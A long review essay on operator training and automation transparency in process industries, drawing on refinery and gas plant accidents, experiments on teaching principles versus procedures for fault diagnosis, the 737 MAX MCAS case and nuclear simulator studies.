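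Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, also had a false valve indication on 24 July 1994. After a lightning strike started a fire, staff shut down the nearby units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. *Explosion et incendies*, a note by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, explains that a low-level alarm led to the closure of several valves. When the level recovered, one valve failed to reopen, although the control room display showed it as open.

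At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel that could empty only through the pressure relief system. Liquid reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe there broke. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, reports that about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) records 26 injuries and no deaths, and describes a cascade of alarms while staff were trying to restart a compressor.

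A mass balance on the vessel would have shown that liquid was accumulating, regardless of the valve indicator's reading. The CSB compares the accident with Texas City and reports that the control system did not calculate a mass balance and the operators did not know how to calculate one. The screens showed the unit in separate sections, with no overview. British investigators recommended adding an overview and, where appropriate, mass balance summaries.

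At the Longford gas plant in Australia, operators lacked knowledge of a physical hazard. In September 1998, the flow of warm oil through a heat exchanger stopped, and the steel became cold enough to turn brittle. When operators restored the warm oil, the exchanger broke, and the explosion and fire killed two workers. Their training had not prepared them for the danger of restoring a lost flow in these conditions, which is usually a sensible response to a disturbance.

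Embrey, who worked on a review of the training issues at Longford, writes that the problems lay in diagnosing the disturbance and in choosing and carrying out corrective actions. Operators in the process industries typically get a short classroom course on basic principles and learn most of the rest on the job. They may wait years to see the full range of disturbances, and a rare one may never occur during their training.

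### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, seventeen years after Texas City, another overflow killed two workers at a refinery that BP operated near Toledo, Ohio. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a small upset the evening before.

The accident began in a drum that separated water from naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The naphtha left through an upright pipe whose opening stood above the water. About six weeks earlier, the refinery had started using a new gauge to measure the water level. Water would reach the opening at a reading of 100 per cent on the old gauge but 69 per cent on the new one. Nobody had told the operators about this difference.

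At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September, an operator partly closed the water outlet. The reading climbed until about 11:45 p.m. and then stayed at 69 per cent. Water was spilling into the naphtha, but on the old scale 69 per cent meant that the drum still had room. An operator who knew the new calibration would have recognised the problem immediately. Process knowledge gave a weaker clue, since a level that stops rising without any change to the outlet suggests that water is leaving by another route.

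The water upset equipment downstream, and the next morning a vibrating pipe broke and leaked naphtha. Staff shut down one unit and bypassed another, the coker gas plant, but kept the main crude oil tower running. At about 5:40 that evening, the naphtha drum was filling rapidly and its reading was 89 per cent. A board operator opened a valve to the bypassed gas plant, intending to store the excess there.

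The bypass had left an open path for gas from a tower in that plant to the fuel gas drum, which supplied the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The day shift had also closed the tower's bottom outlet, but the night shift did not know this. Naphtha filled the tower and began to overflow into the fuel gas drum at about 6:09 p.m. The missing process knowledge was which pipes were connected and which valves were open that day, and no one could have worked this out from general theory.

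Two gauges on the fuel gas drum then gave different readings. A radar gauge, which does not depend on the liquid's density, showed liquid at the top of the measured range. A pressure-based gauge levelled off at about 67 per cent because it was calibrated for a liquid almost as dense as water, and the naphtha in the drum was only about 0.72 times as dense as water. The operators thought the drum contained a solution of water and amine, a chemical that removes sulphur compounds from gas. Someone who knew how both gauges worked could have inferred from the different readings that the liquid was much lighter than that solution.

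When workers opened a small valve at the pressure-based gauge, its reading fell to zero, so the drum falsely appeared to be emptying. Two workers released naphtha from the drum onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m. and killed them both. At 7:04 a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

The operators had little time or attention for such reasoning. The control system recorded 3,712 alarms in twelve hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. The CSB considers more than ten in ten minutes too many for a person to respond to effectively. The refinery has since revised its alarm policy and, according to the CSB, now tracks alarm floods daily and monthly.

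In these accidents, knowing what an indicator measured and when it would be wrong mattered more than knowing how a controller calculated its output. Conventional instruments misled the operators, so the accidents provide no direct evidence about learned algorithms. They also differ from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the hidden behaviour of the automation was a central problem.

### How far accident reports can be trusted as evidence

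Investigators know how the accident ended. They can spend months calculating the level in a tower and can pick out the few readings that mattered, whereas the operators had to find them among hundreds of others. Investigators can easily say afterwards that a mass balance would have exposed the fault, but it is much harder to know whether a well-trained operator would have thought of doing one at 10:10 that morning.

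Investigators can also describe the same actions differently. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's investigation of Texas City gave a major role to employees' failure to follow procedures. The CSB found that many of the same deviations had been common in earlier startups, and that managers had neither kept the procedure up to date nor investigated the problems. Readers might recommend stricter discipline or better procedures and supervision, depending on which account they read.

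Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Embrey points out that most plants record failures to handle a disturbance but not successful interventions. If operators with good process knowledge stopped a hundred leaks early, those leaks would not appear in a collection of disasters. We also can't learn from such a collection how often operators with the same gaps in their knowledge ran a plant safely.

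On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a near-accident that began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island, with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stayed open, but it did not end in a meltdown. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Comparing the two events cannot isolate the effect of the operators' knowledge, because Davis-Besse was still starting up at the time.

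Other causes would have remained no matter how much the operators knew. At Texas City, the board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, was running three units alone, and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. Supervisors had postponed repairing the level gauge, and the sight glass that might have shown that the gauge was wrong had been unreadable for years. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

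The CSB concluded that an automatic interlock could have stopped the overflow at Toledo by closing the naphtha feed valve when the level in the gas plant's tower got too high. Designers had considered one before the plant opened and may have removed it from the plans in 2016. In 2019 a similar overflow had reached the fuel gas drum without causing a disaster, which gave the refinery another chance to install an interlock.

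## Does teaching operators how the process works improve fault diagnosis?

The Texas City investigation could not show whether a lesson on mass balances would have prevented the overflow, because nobody can rerun the accident with a better-trained crew. Experimenters can test the effect of training more directly by teaching groups of people about a simulated plant in different ways, giving every group the same faults, and comparing how well the groups handle them.

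Researchers have tested this experimentally since the 1960s, with conflicting results. Knowing the principles of the process made no difference or even hindered diagnosis in some experiments, but helped in others, mostly when the fault was unfamiliar. The question matters to training departments because trainees could spend the time used for classroom theory practising on a simulator instead.

### Experiments in which theory did not help

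In an early test, Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan (1977) compared how well trainees who had learned theory, diagnostic rules or neither diagnosed familiar and novel faults. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, summarize this experiment and an older one. People given procedural instruction did no worse than people taught principles, and sometimes did better, even on novel faults, where one would expect theory to help.

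Some rules can help with faults they do not name, because they only tell the operator where to look. On the example tank, the rule "when the level is steady, compare the two flows" would reveal a leak whatever had caused it. Linou and Kontogiannis (2004) taught rules of this sort, including one to check for flow problems in the overhead system, the equipment at the top of a column. The writer of such a rule has to understand the plant, so an experiment that compares teaching theory with teaching rules is partly comparing reasoning done by the trainer in advance with reasoning done by the operator during the fault.

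*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) lists the 1977 experiment among five studies of process control in which teaching theories, fundamentals or principles did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Another of the five is Rouse and Morris's own experiment, first described in Morris's doctoral thesis, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), and later published as an article, *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985). The thesis and the article therefore count as one result.

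The experiment used PLANT, a computer simulation of a generic production process. Participants had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions, and the first received nothing else. The second also learned principles (the dynamic relationships in the system), the third also learned procedures (guidelines for running it), and the fourth learned both and how they were related.

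The type of instruction had no effect on production. The two groups with procedures controlled the system more steadily, while principles had no apparent effect on performance. The four groups did not differ on unfamiliar failures. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, so a failure to learn the principles does not explain these results.

PLANT, often cited as evidence for teaching procedures over principles, supports that view for steady control. Neither helped with unfamiliar failures. The fourth group's result is the most discouraging for trainers, because these participants knew both the procedures and the reasons behind them, as many courses intend, and still had no advantage. Morris recommended putting effort into good procedures, being selective about theory, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have. The designers of the distillation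 simulator wrote that traditional training overemphasizes theory, but they drew on research with PLANT and similar simulations, so their opinion adds little independent evidence.

Rouse and Morris found the same pattern outside process control. A review of seven studies of electronics troubleshooting concluded that scores on theory tests did not correlate with job performance. In one of the seven, Williams and Whitmore tested the same people immediately after training and again three years later. By the second test, the participants had forgotten much of the theory but had become better at troubleshooting. Experience is the most likely reason they improved, but the study doesn't show whether the theory, before they forgot it, helped them learn from that experience.

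In two studies of mathematics, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about the mathematics, while students who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems. In both fields, people seem to have improved most at tasks that resembled their training. If the same is true of plant operators, a written exam on thermodynamics is a poor way to find out who can diagnose a fault.

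### A control panel where understanding helped

Kieras and Bovair (1983) obtained a very different result with a much simpler machine in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. The machine had a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and a few indicator lights, and the aim was to make one light flash. Twenty participants learned ten procedures by rote, eight of them for malfunctions. Another twenty first studied a diagram and a description of what was inside the machine.

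The description presented the machine as a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, which store it. The selector determines which accumulator supplies the weapon, and a button fires it. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz on the description correctly before continuing. Both groups then received the same training in the ten procedures.

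Participants who knew the structure learned a procedure in an average of 194 seconds, compared with 270 for the rote group. They also remembered the procedures better. Over three tests, the last a week later, they carried out a correct procedure in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group.

The most interesting difference was in how often the groups took shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put needless steps into some of the procedures, such as trying to fire even though the booster's light had stayed dark when the power came on. A week after training, participants who knew the structure skipped such steps in 48 per cent of the cases where they could, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

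Learning the structure took about 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so this group spent about six minutes longer in training overall. If further procedures had saved time at the same rate, the group would have made up the time spent on the lesson after fifteen procedures in total. A refinery has many more procedures, but its structure also takes much longer to learn.

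Knowing the structure did not help with every malfunction. In one, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapon did not fire, which meant that the weapon itself was broken. At least 80 per cent of participants in each group went on to try the second accumulator, although the diagram shows that this could not work. Participants who knew the structure were also more likely to conclude wrongly that the machine could not be made to work and give up without pressing the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of their errors, compared with 5 per cent of the rote group's.

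In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who didn't know the structure tried an average of 23 actions per malfunction, compared with 9 for the five who knew it. With practice, both groups got down to about 8 by the final run. Trial and error on the laboratory panel did no harm beyond taking more time, but an operator who tries valves at random in a refinery can start a fire.

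### Connections or general principles?

The starship description contained a story, an account of what each component did, and a map of which control acted on which part. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated these in an experiment with 30 participants. The table shows the average number of actions participants tried before they got the machine to work or decided that it couldn't.

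| | Without the starship story | With the starship story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about what the controls connect to | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Information about what the controls connect to | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Participants in the top right cell had studied the weapon's invented physics, including its crystals and rings of stored energy, and passed a test on it. They knew roughly how power moved through the system but not which switch affected which path. Participants in the bottom left cell knew the connections but not what the machine was for, and they did just as well as participants who had the full description.

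Kieras concluded that the connections mattered and the general principles did not. The first claim is solid, but the second is weaker because each of the top two cells had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from principles. The physics was also fictional, and people could not use it to work out any switch setting. Real physics is sometimes useful in this way, as when an operator knows that the pipe after a closed steam valve should cool down.

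Kieras and Bovair's explanation is that knowing how a device works helps people only if they can infer from it what to do. This knowledge can be shallow. For someone looking for missing liquid in the distillation column, a list of the pipes that leave the reflux tank is more useful than the theory of why alcohol boils first.

A study of fault-finding by Patrick and Haines (1988) supports the same conclusion. According to Sauer and colleagues' summary, one group learned diagnostic heuristics and the other heard a "technical story" about how the system's components functioned. The groups did equally well on familiar faults, but the group that heard the story did better on novel ones. Shepherd and colleagues had found the opposite eleven years earlier.

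### The cabin air simulation

Several later experiments used the Cabin Air Management System, a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. In it, automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. These quantities affect one another, so pumping in nitrogen, for instance, also cools the cabin.

The operator's two main tasks are to keep all five quantities within limits and to find and repair faults. The operator also acknowledges alarms and records the oxygen tank's level every three minutes. Researchers use these two minor tasks to measure how much attention the operator has left from the main ones.

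Sauer and colleagues trained 25 students and staff at the University of Hull for about six hours. The procedure group learned to follow a fault-finding guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected one another, the instructor told them that following the procedures was the most efficient approach. The system group practised the same faults, but the instructor grouped them by type and asked trainees to predict each fault's symptoms and explain afterwards what had happened. Both groups could use the guide during the test.

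The analysis covers only the 17 participants who came back for a second test eight months later. In the first test, the system group scored 2.6 out of 6 for understanding of the system, and the procedure group scored 0.7. But this better understanding made little difference to performance. Over the two tests, the cabin was outside its limits 3.7 per cent of the time for the system group and 4.6 per cent for the procedure group. The system group's first diagnosis was wrong for 17.2 per cent of faults, and the procedure group's for 14.2 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

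The experiment had so few participants that it was likely to miss real differences. The researchers put its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, at 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the measure. They also noticed that the system group intervened often, making 1.59 manual adjustments a minute during the hardest faults of the first test, against 0.47 in the procedure group. Some of the system group switched more subsystems to manual than they could handle and pushed the cabin outside its limits themselves. The researchers suspected overconfidence but had not measured it.

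*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) reported a clearer benefit. Its participants also had six hours of training that emphasized either system knowledge or procedures. They then worked for three hours, with loud noise during the second hour. The system group was better at the main control task, especially when faults were unfamiliar or complex, but the procedure group did better at the minor tasks and suffered less from the noise.

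These are probably two reports of one experiment, because the first test in the earlier paper also lasted three hours, with noise in the middle hour, though its analysis covers only the first hour. If so, the results are not a failure followed by a separate success. The later analysis used more hours of data and may have included the people who never returned for the second test, so it had a better chance of finding a difference.

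The result for noise suggests that relying on principle knowledge in an emergency is risky. Reasoning from causes takes attention, and an alarm flood like the one at Toledo leaves operators little of it.

### Advice on how to think

In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008), Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues used the cabin simulation to test training in six "heuristic rules", which are general advice on how to approach a fault. Two of the rules were to avoid confusing one fault with another and to act even when a situation was unfamiliar. Because the rules contain no information about cabins or oxygen, they are neither principle knowledge nor diagnostic rules.

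The participants were 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, with an average age of 18. All had about four hours of training, mostly in procedures. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 trainees learned the heuristic rules, while the other 20 learned how the European space programme recruits astronauts. A week later, everyone took a 70-minute test that included three practised faults, three novel faults and two complex faults, in which trainees could neither repair the fault nor use the obvious control.

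| Measure | With heuristic rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, novel faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, novel faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Time to acknowledge an alarm | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Missed recordings of the tank level | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| Fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 53.6 | 36.7 |

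Over the six faults that trainees could diagnose, the rules prevented about one wrong diagnosis per person, which is a large benefit from 25 minutes of training. The researchers expected the rules to help more with novel faults, but they helped about as much with practised ones. Trainees who had the rules did not understand the process any better. On a test of their mental model of the system, they scored 9.6 out of 21, and the others scored 10.4.

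However, the trainees taught the rules felt more tired, and they controlled the cabin less well during novel and complex faults. They also did worse on the two minor tasks, but chance could plausibly explain those differences. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, since the advice on diagnosis encouraged caution and the advice on control encouraged quick action.

The experiment probably slightly overstates how much the rules help. During the test, participants could see the rules on a card beside each screen, on three posters and in a large projection on the wall. The comparison group also learned nothing useful while the others studied the rules, and half an hour of extra practice might have helped that group just as much.

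Earlier studies of heuristic rules had produced mixed results too. Apprentices at automated production plants worked more systematically and made fewer diagnostic errors after learning such rules. Rules improved control of a simulated bread factory, but in a simulated manufacturing task they made people more systematic without improving control. In another experiment, a single rule that people could follow without knowing why it worked was enough to improve performance. The rule was to always choose a setting halfway between the present production level and the target.

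### Why the results conflict

A likely reason is that "theory" meant different things in different experiments. According to Rouse and Morris, technical training courses often emphasize subjects such as thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and electricity. These subjects apply to every plant, so learning them does little to help an operator decide which valve to check in a particular one. Knowledge of a particular system's parts and connections helped more, both on Kieras's control panel and in Patrick and Haines's study. Experiments that found no benefit from theory are therefore weak evidence against teaching operators which pipe feeds which tank.

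This can't be the whole explanation. PLANT's principles were the dynamic relationships of the simulated system, which sounds closer to plant-specific causes than to textbook physics, and they still had no visible effect. The tasks also differ in how much reasoning they require. On the control panel, power either reaches a component or it doesn't, and nothing changes until someone moves a switch, so a short chain of inference leads to the answer. In a process with delays and several changing quantities, the operator has to work out a cause's effects over time while keeping production going.

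Diagnosis also requires operators to reason backwards from effects to the fault, while courses usually explain what a fault would do to the plant. Sauer and colleagues note that people generally find it harder to reason backwards from effects than forwards from causes. For example, a trainee may know that a leak makes the controller close the tank's outlet valve, but still look at a valve that is 45 per cent open and not think of a leak.

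People may also fail to use what they know. In the problem-solving studies that Rouse and Morris reviewed, people could successfully apply a clue, an analogy or a general principle only after being told when it was relevant. Physics students kept some of their mistaken everyday ideas about motion even after university courses taught them the correct ones. On this view, the PLANT participants had the right knowledge but no practice in applying it to a failure.

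The fourth PLANT group also poses a difficulty for this explanation, since its members learned how the principles and procedures were connected. But they read about the connection, while the system group in the cabin simulation had to predict and explain symptoms for hours with an instructor who challenged their mistakes. The system group's advantage in control may come as much from this guided practice as from the facts they learned. None of these experiments separated the two, for example by giving the procedure group the same questioning without the lessons about the system.

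### Length of training, experience and novelty

Short training probably hid some effects. In the 2008 experiment, the trainees without heuristic rules misdiagnosed nearly half of the faults they had practised, even with a guide to consult. People who struggle with familiar faults are unlikely to have attention to spare for working out unfamiliar ones. The participants at Hull had about two more hours of training, and their first diagnosis was wrong for only 9 per cent of practised faults and 22.5 per cent of novel ones. They were also older and mostly scientists and engineers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the extra training.

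None of the participants in these cabin experiments was an experienced operator. Sauer and colleagues expect heuristic rules to help novices most, because experts already follow such rules without thinking about them. Principle knowledge might instead be more helpful to people who no longer have to concentrate on the basic controls. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require giving the same lessons to novices and working operators.

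Differences between participants may add noise to the results. Frank and Kluge (2017) cite studies in which general mental ability and memory affected how well people retained a skill, and they investigated whether the same abilities matter when people face a new problem in a simulated process control task. In an experiment with groups of seven and ten people, a couple of unusually able participants could hide a real training effect or create a false one.

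The experiments also differ in what they count as a new fault. In the cabin simulation, a "novel" fault was one that participants had not met but that was of the same general type as those they had practised. Someone who had learned to deal with a leaking oxygen valve might then face a blocked one, and a good diagnostic rule could cover both. The complex faults required more invention. If the cooler and its control panel both failed, the operator could lower the temperature by letting in cold nitrogen, but only if they knew that nitrogen cools the cabin. The system group's advantage was greatest with less familiar and complex faults, where a rule written for a different fault would be least useful.

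The experimenters had anticipated even the complex faults and knew they were manageable. In theory, process knowledge helps operators handle events that no designer foresaw, which a laboratory can only approximate. The experiments could therefore underestimate the value of this knowledge in the rarest emergencies, or overestimate it if real emergencies are too complicated for anyone to reason through in time.

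The answer depends on which part of fault management the researchers measured. In the cabin simulation, system knowledge most clearly helped people compensate for faults by keeping the cabin within limits. Heuristic rules improved diagnosis but made control worse on the harder faults. An older study by Landeweerd found that people's ability to diagnose faults was independent of their ability to control a process. A training course can therefore succeed on diagnosis and fail on control, or the reverse.

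Of these explanations, the type of principle has the best support, because Kieras varied it directly and found a large effect. Guided practice in using knowledge comes next, though the evidence for it is indirect. The length of training and the participants' lack of experience are plausible reasons for weak results, but the experimenters didn't deliberately vary either one.

### What this means for a training course

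Later research focused less on whether to teach principles or procedures and more on how people practise. Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) compared repeated drill with training in which people practise shifting their attention between parts of the task. As in earlier research, the best training depended on whether the fault was familiar. Drill led to the best diagnosis of familiar faults, while attention training combined with training in keeping track of the overall situation helped people diagnose novel ones. Attention training improved control less than the researchers had expected.

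Hockey and colleagues recommend that training for safety-critical work develop skill in using both procedures and system knowledge. Their results support this, because each group did better on a different part of the job. Embrey's approach is compatible with this recommendation. It teaches diagnostic rules along with the symptoms that distinguish similar faults, and working out those symptoms takes knowledge of the plant.

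A course along these lines would spend little time on general physics and more on the plant's own connections, flows and limits, which it would teach through faults. An instructor could freeze the simulator, ask what a leak in a certain pipe would do to each reading, and then show the readings and ask for the cause. Trainees would also need practice in leaving the controllers alone when they are working properly, because the system group took over too many of them. The experiments support each of these elements to some degree, but they did not test the combination.

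### The missing comparison with algorithm knowledge

These experiments compared teaching principles with teaching procedures, diagnostic rules or general advice. None compared a group that studied the plant with a group that studied its automatic controllers, so they don't show whether operators benefit more from knowing the process or the algorithm. The finding that theory often fails to help is therefore not a reason to teach control algorithms instead.

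The cabin simulation comes closest to the question because controllers run it and some of its faults are in the controllers, but its results mix knowledge of the process with knowledge of the controllers. The practised faults in the Hull tests were leaks and valves stuck open. Three of the four novel faults were setpoint failures, in which an automatic controller stops working and the operator has to take over. Participants misdiagnosed the novel faults more than twice as often as the practised ones. Sauer and colleagues attribute this to novelty, but faults in the controllers may have been harder to recognise than faults in the pipework.

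An operator needs some algorithm knowledge to recognise a setpoint failure. In the simulation, a controller should act when a quantity reaches the edge of its normal range. An operator who knows this will suspect a fault when the oxygen level passes that edge and the controller does nothing. The system group learned how the system's components interacted and may also have learned about the controllers, so process knowledge alone may not explain their better control.

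By analogy, Kieras's result suggests that operators may benefit more from learning what a controller measures, which valve it moves and when it should act than from learning its equation. The equation resembles the weapon's physics, which people learned but could not apply, while the other facts are more like the connections on the control panel. To test this, an experimenter would need four groups, taught about the plant, the controllers, both or neither, and would have to give them new faults to diagnose, half in the equipment and half in the automation.

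## Does showing operators what the automation is doing help them?

Operators can learn about the algorithm through training, but designers can also put some of this information on the screen, so that operators can see what a controller is doing instead of remembering or guessing. Researchers call this automation transparency. In simulator tests with licensed nuclear crews, it helped when the automation consisted of local devices such as level controllers, but not when a program carried out a whole start-up.

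### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposed ways. "Seeing-into" transparency makes the automation itself visible, including its goals, abilities, activity, inner workings and effects. "Seeing-through" transparency keeps the automation from being noticed, so that people seem to be working directly on the task. Designers of remotely controlled robots often want this second kind. If the robot responds without delay and gives good feedback, the operator feels present at the distant site.

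For the example tank, a seeing-through screen might show only the level and a box for entering the desired level. A seeing-into screen would add the controller's mode, its setpoint and the valve position it commands. When the tank leaks at 2 t/h, the level settles back at 2.0 m on both screens, but the seeing-into screen also shows that the valve has moved from 50 to 45 per cent. Designers could instead reveal the leak by showing the two flows, which would display the process rather than the controller.

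A large plant has far more automatic devices than one person can follow, and Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing operators the workings of all of them would almost certainly cause overload. They also suggest using the word "apparency" for seeing into the automation, to end the confusion over "transparency", but human factors researchers still usually write "transparency".

### Hidden automation in the 737 MAX

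Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as their example of seeing-through design that failed. Boeing mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. To make the new model handle like the old ones, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor indicated during manual flight that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Nothing in the cockpit showed pilots when MCAS was doing this.

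Before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the MCAS software, which pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots had to counteract MCAS while knowing little or nothing about it. Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. The company had considered a warning light for an MCAS failure but merged it with the light for another system.

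Boeing assumed MCAS would never need human help, yet relied on the pilots to save the aircraft if MCAS malfunctioned. The crashes are strong evidence against doing both, but they do not show that every automatic function needs a display. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had acted only on consistent readings from several sensors.

### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

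Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in three experiments on a full-scope simulator, which imitates a whole nuclear plant. Two of the experiments concerned automation of individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, explain the main types of device:

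| Device | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action that would be unsafe in the present situation |
| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as temperature, pressure or power |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating range |
| Protection | Keeps a value within its safety limit |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order |

An operator who can't see what these devices are doing may find that a pump won't start or a valve has moved, with no obvious reason. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes how the experimenters made the devices' activity visible. The screens showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and separate displays gave more detail about controllers and programs. The crews also received verbal messages about what the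 automation was doing.

With this information, crews detected more process deviations and responded faster to minor and major upsets. They achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence, and they rated the work as less complex. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, improved only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. That result is uncertain because the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings partly measure confidence.

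In the remaining experiment, a program carried out the procedures for taking the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent reactor power. Jamieson describes the program in slides included in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian forum. If the program met a problem, it paused, kept the plant in its current state and waited for an operator to solve the problem and press "Continue". Two extra displays showed past and current activity, upcoming actions and any alerts. Crews without these displays had to work out the state of the plant from the process readings.

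The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews that had them detected fewer process deviations and checked information less often. Yet according to Jamieson's slides, the operators generally liked the design, and the displays increased their trust in the automation.

van de Merwe and colleagues record the direction of these effects and not their size. The results therefore support transparency for component automation without showing whether the gain would justify rebuilding a control room's screens.

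### Why the start-up displays did not help

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the process and the program at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their eyes away from the process. This is one possible explanation for why they missed deviations in the plant. However, the component experiments also had some separate displays. The important difference may be that those experiments also showed automatic activity beside the equipment, where operators were already looking.

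Higher trust could have had a similar effect. An operator who can watch a program complete each step has less reason to check the plant independently, and these crews did check less.

The displays also seem to have been least helpful when operators most needed them. According to Jamieson's slides, operators found that the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would come next, but they found the strategy unclear once the program had paused. A list of steps shows where a procedure stopped, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the plant, which is what the operator needs to find out.

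The design of the experiment may also explain the result. The crews had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, whereas controllers and interlocks are ordinary parts of a nuclear operator's job. Jamieson and Skraaning call the experiment complicated because it varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency. In a later analysis, they looked for moments when crews had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. They did not find the drop in performance they had expected from such a high level of automation, so general disengagement is a less likely cause.

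Competition for attention fits the results best, since it explains why detection got worse as well as why there were no benefits. Researchers could test this explanation by letting crews practice until they are used to the program, then showing its current step beside the pump or valve it is operating.

### Goals, reasons and predictions

Much of the research on transparency uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for military "agents", meaning software or robots that pursue a goal with some independence. It divides the information that an agent should display into three levels. The table applies these levels to the controller of the leaking tank.

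| Level | Information | Leaking tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and aiming at | In automatic, setpoint 2.0 m, closing the outlet valve |
| 2 | Why it is doing so | The level reading is below the setpoint |
| 3 | What it predicts, and how certain that is | The level should return to the setpoint |

An ordinary level controller doesn't calculate predictions, so designers would need a separate model of the tank to fill in the last row. A bigger limitation is that all three rows can be correct without revealing the leak, because the controller's formula doesn't represent leaks. Operators can see from the display why the valve is closing, but they still need process knowledge to ask why the level fell.

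Skraaning and colleagues examined the experiments on the SAT model and found the evidence unconvincing. Researchers had interpreted the levels differently, even within the laboratory that developed the model, so the same information might be at level 2 in one display and at a different level in another. Task performance sometimes improved with more transparency but did not rise consistently from level to level. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and workload changed in only a few comparisons. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a control group with no transparency information.

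This criticism applies mainly to the model. Displays of goals and reasons may still help operators even if three cumulative levels are a poor way to organize them.

### What the reviews find

van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that had appeared by early January 2021. Nine concerned military tasks and only one, by Skraaning and Jamieson, concerned a nuclear plant. The results depended on what people had to do:

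| Task | Papers | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions, mixed effects on speed | No change | Too little evidence |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower | Some improvement |
| Only monitor | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

The row on supervising and intervening is closest to a plant operator's work, but much of its support comes from the nuclear experiments themselves and two papers on unmanned aircraft, so the review adds little independent evidence about plants. In 12 of the 17 papers, the participants were not experts in the task.

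Two later attempts to combine results statistically reached different conclusions. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the average effect across a few studies with varied results can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

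Depending more on automation is only useful when it is right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. When students could see how the program had reached its recommendation, they decided faster and more accurately and found the work easier. Telling them the program's confidence level made no overall difference.

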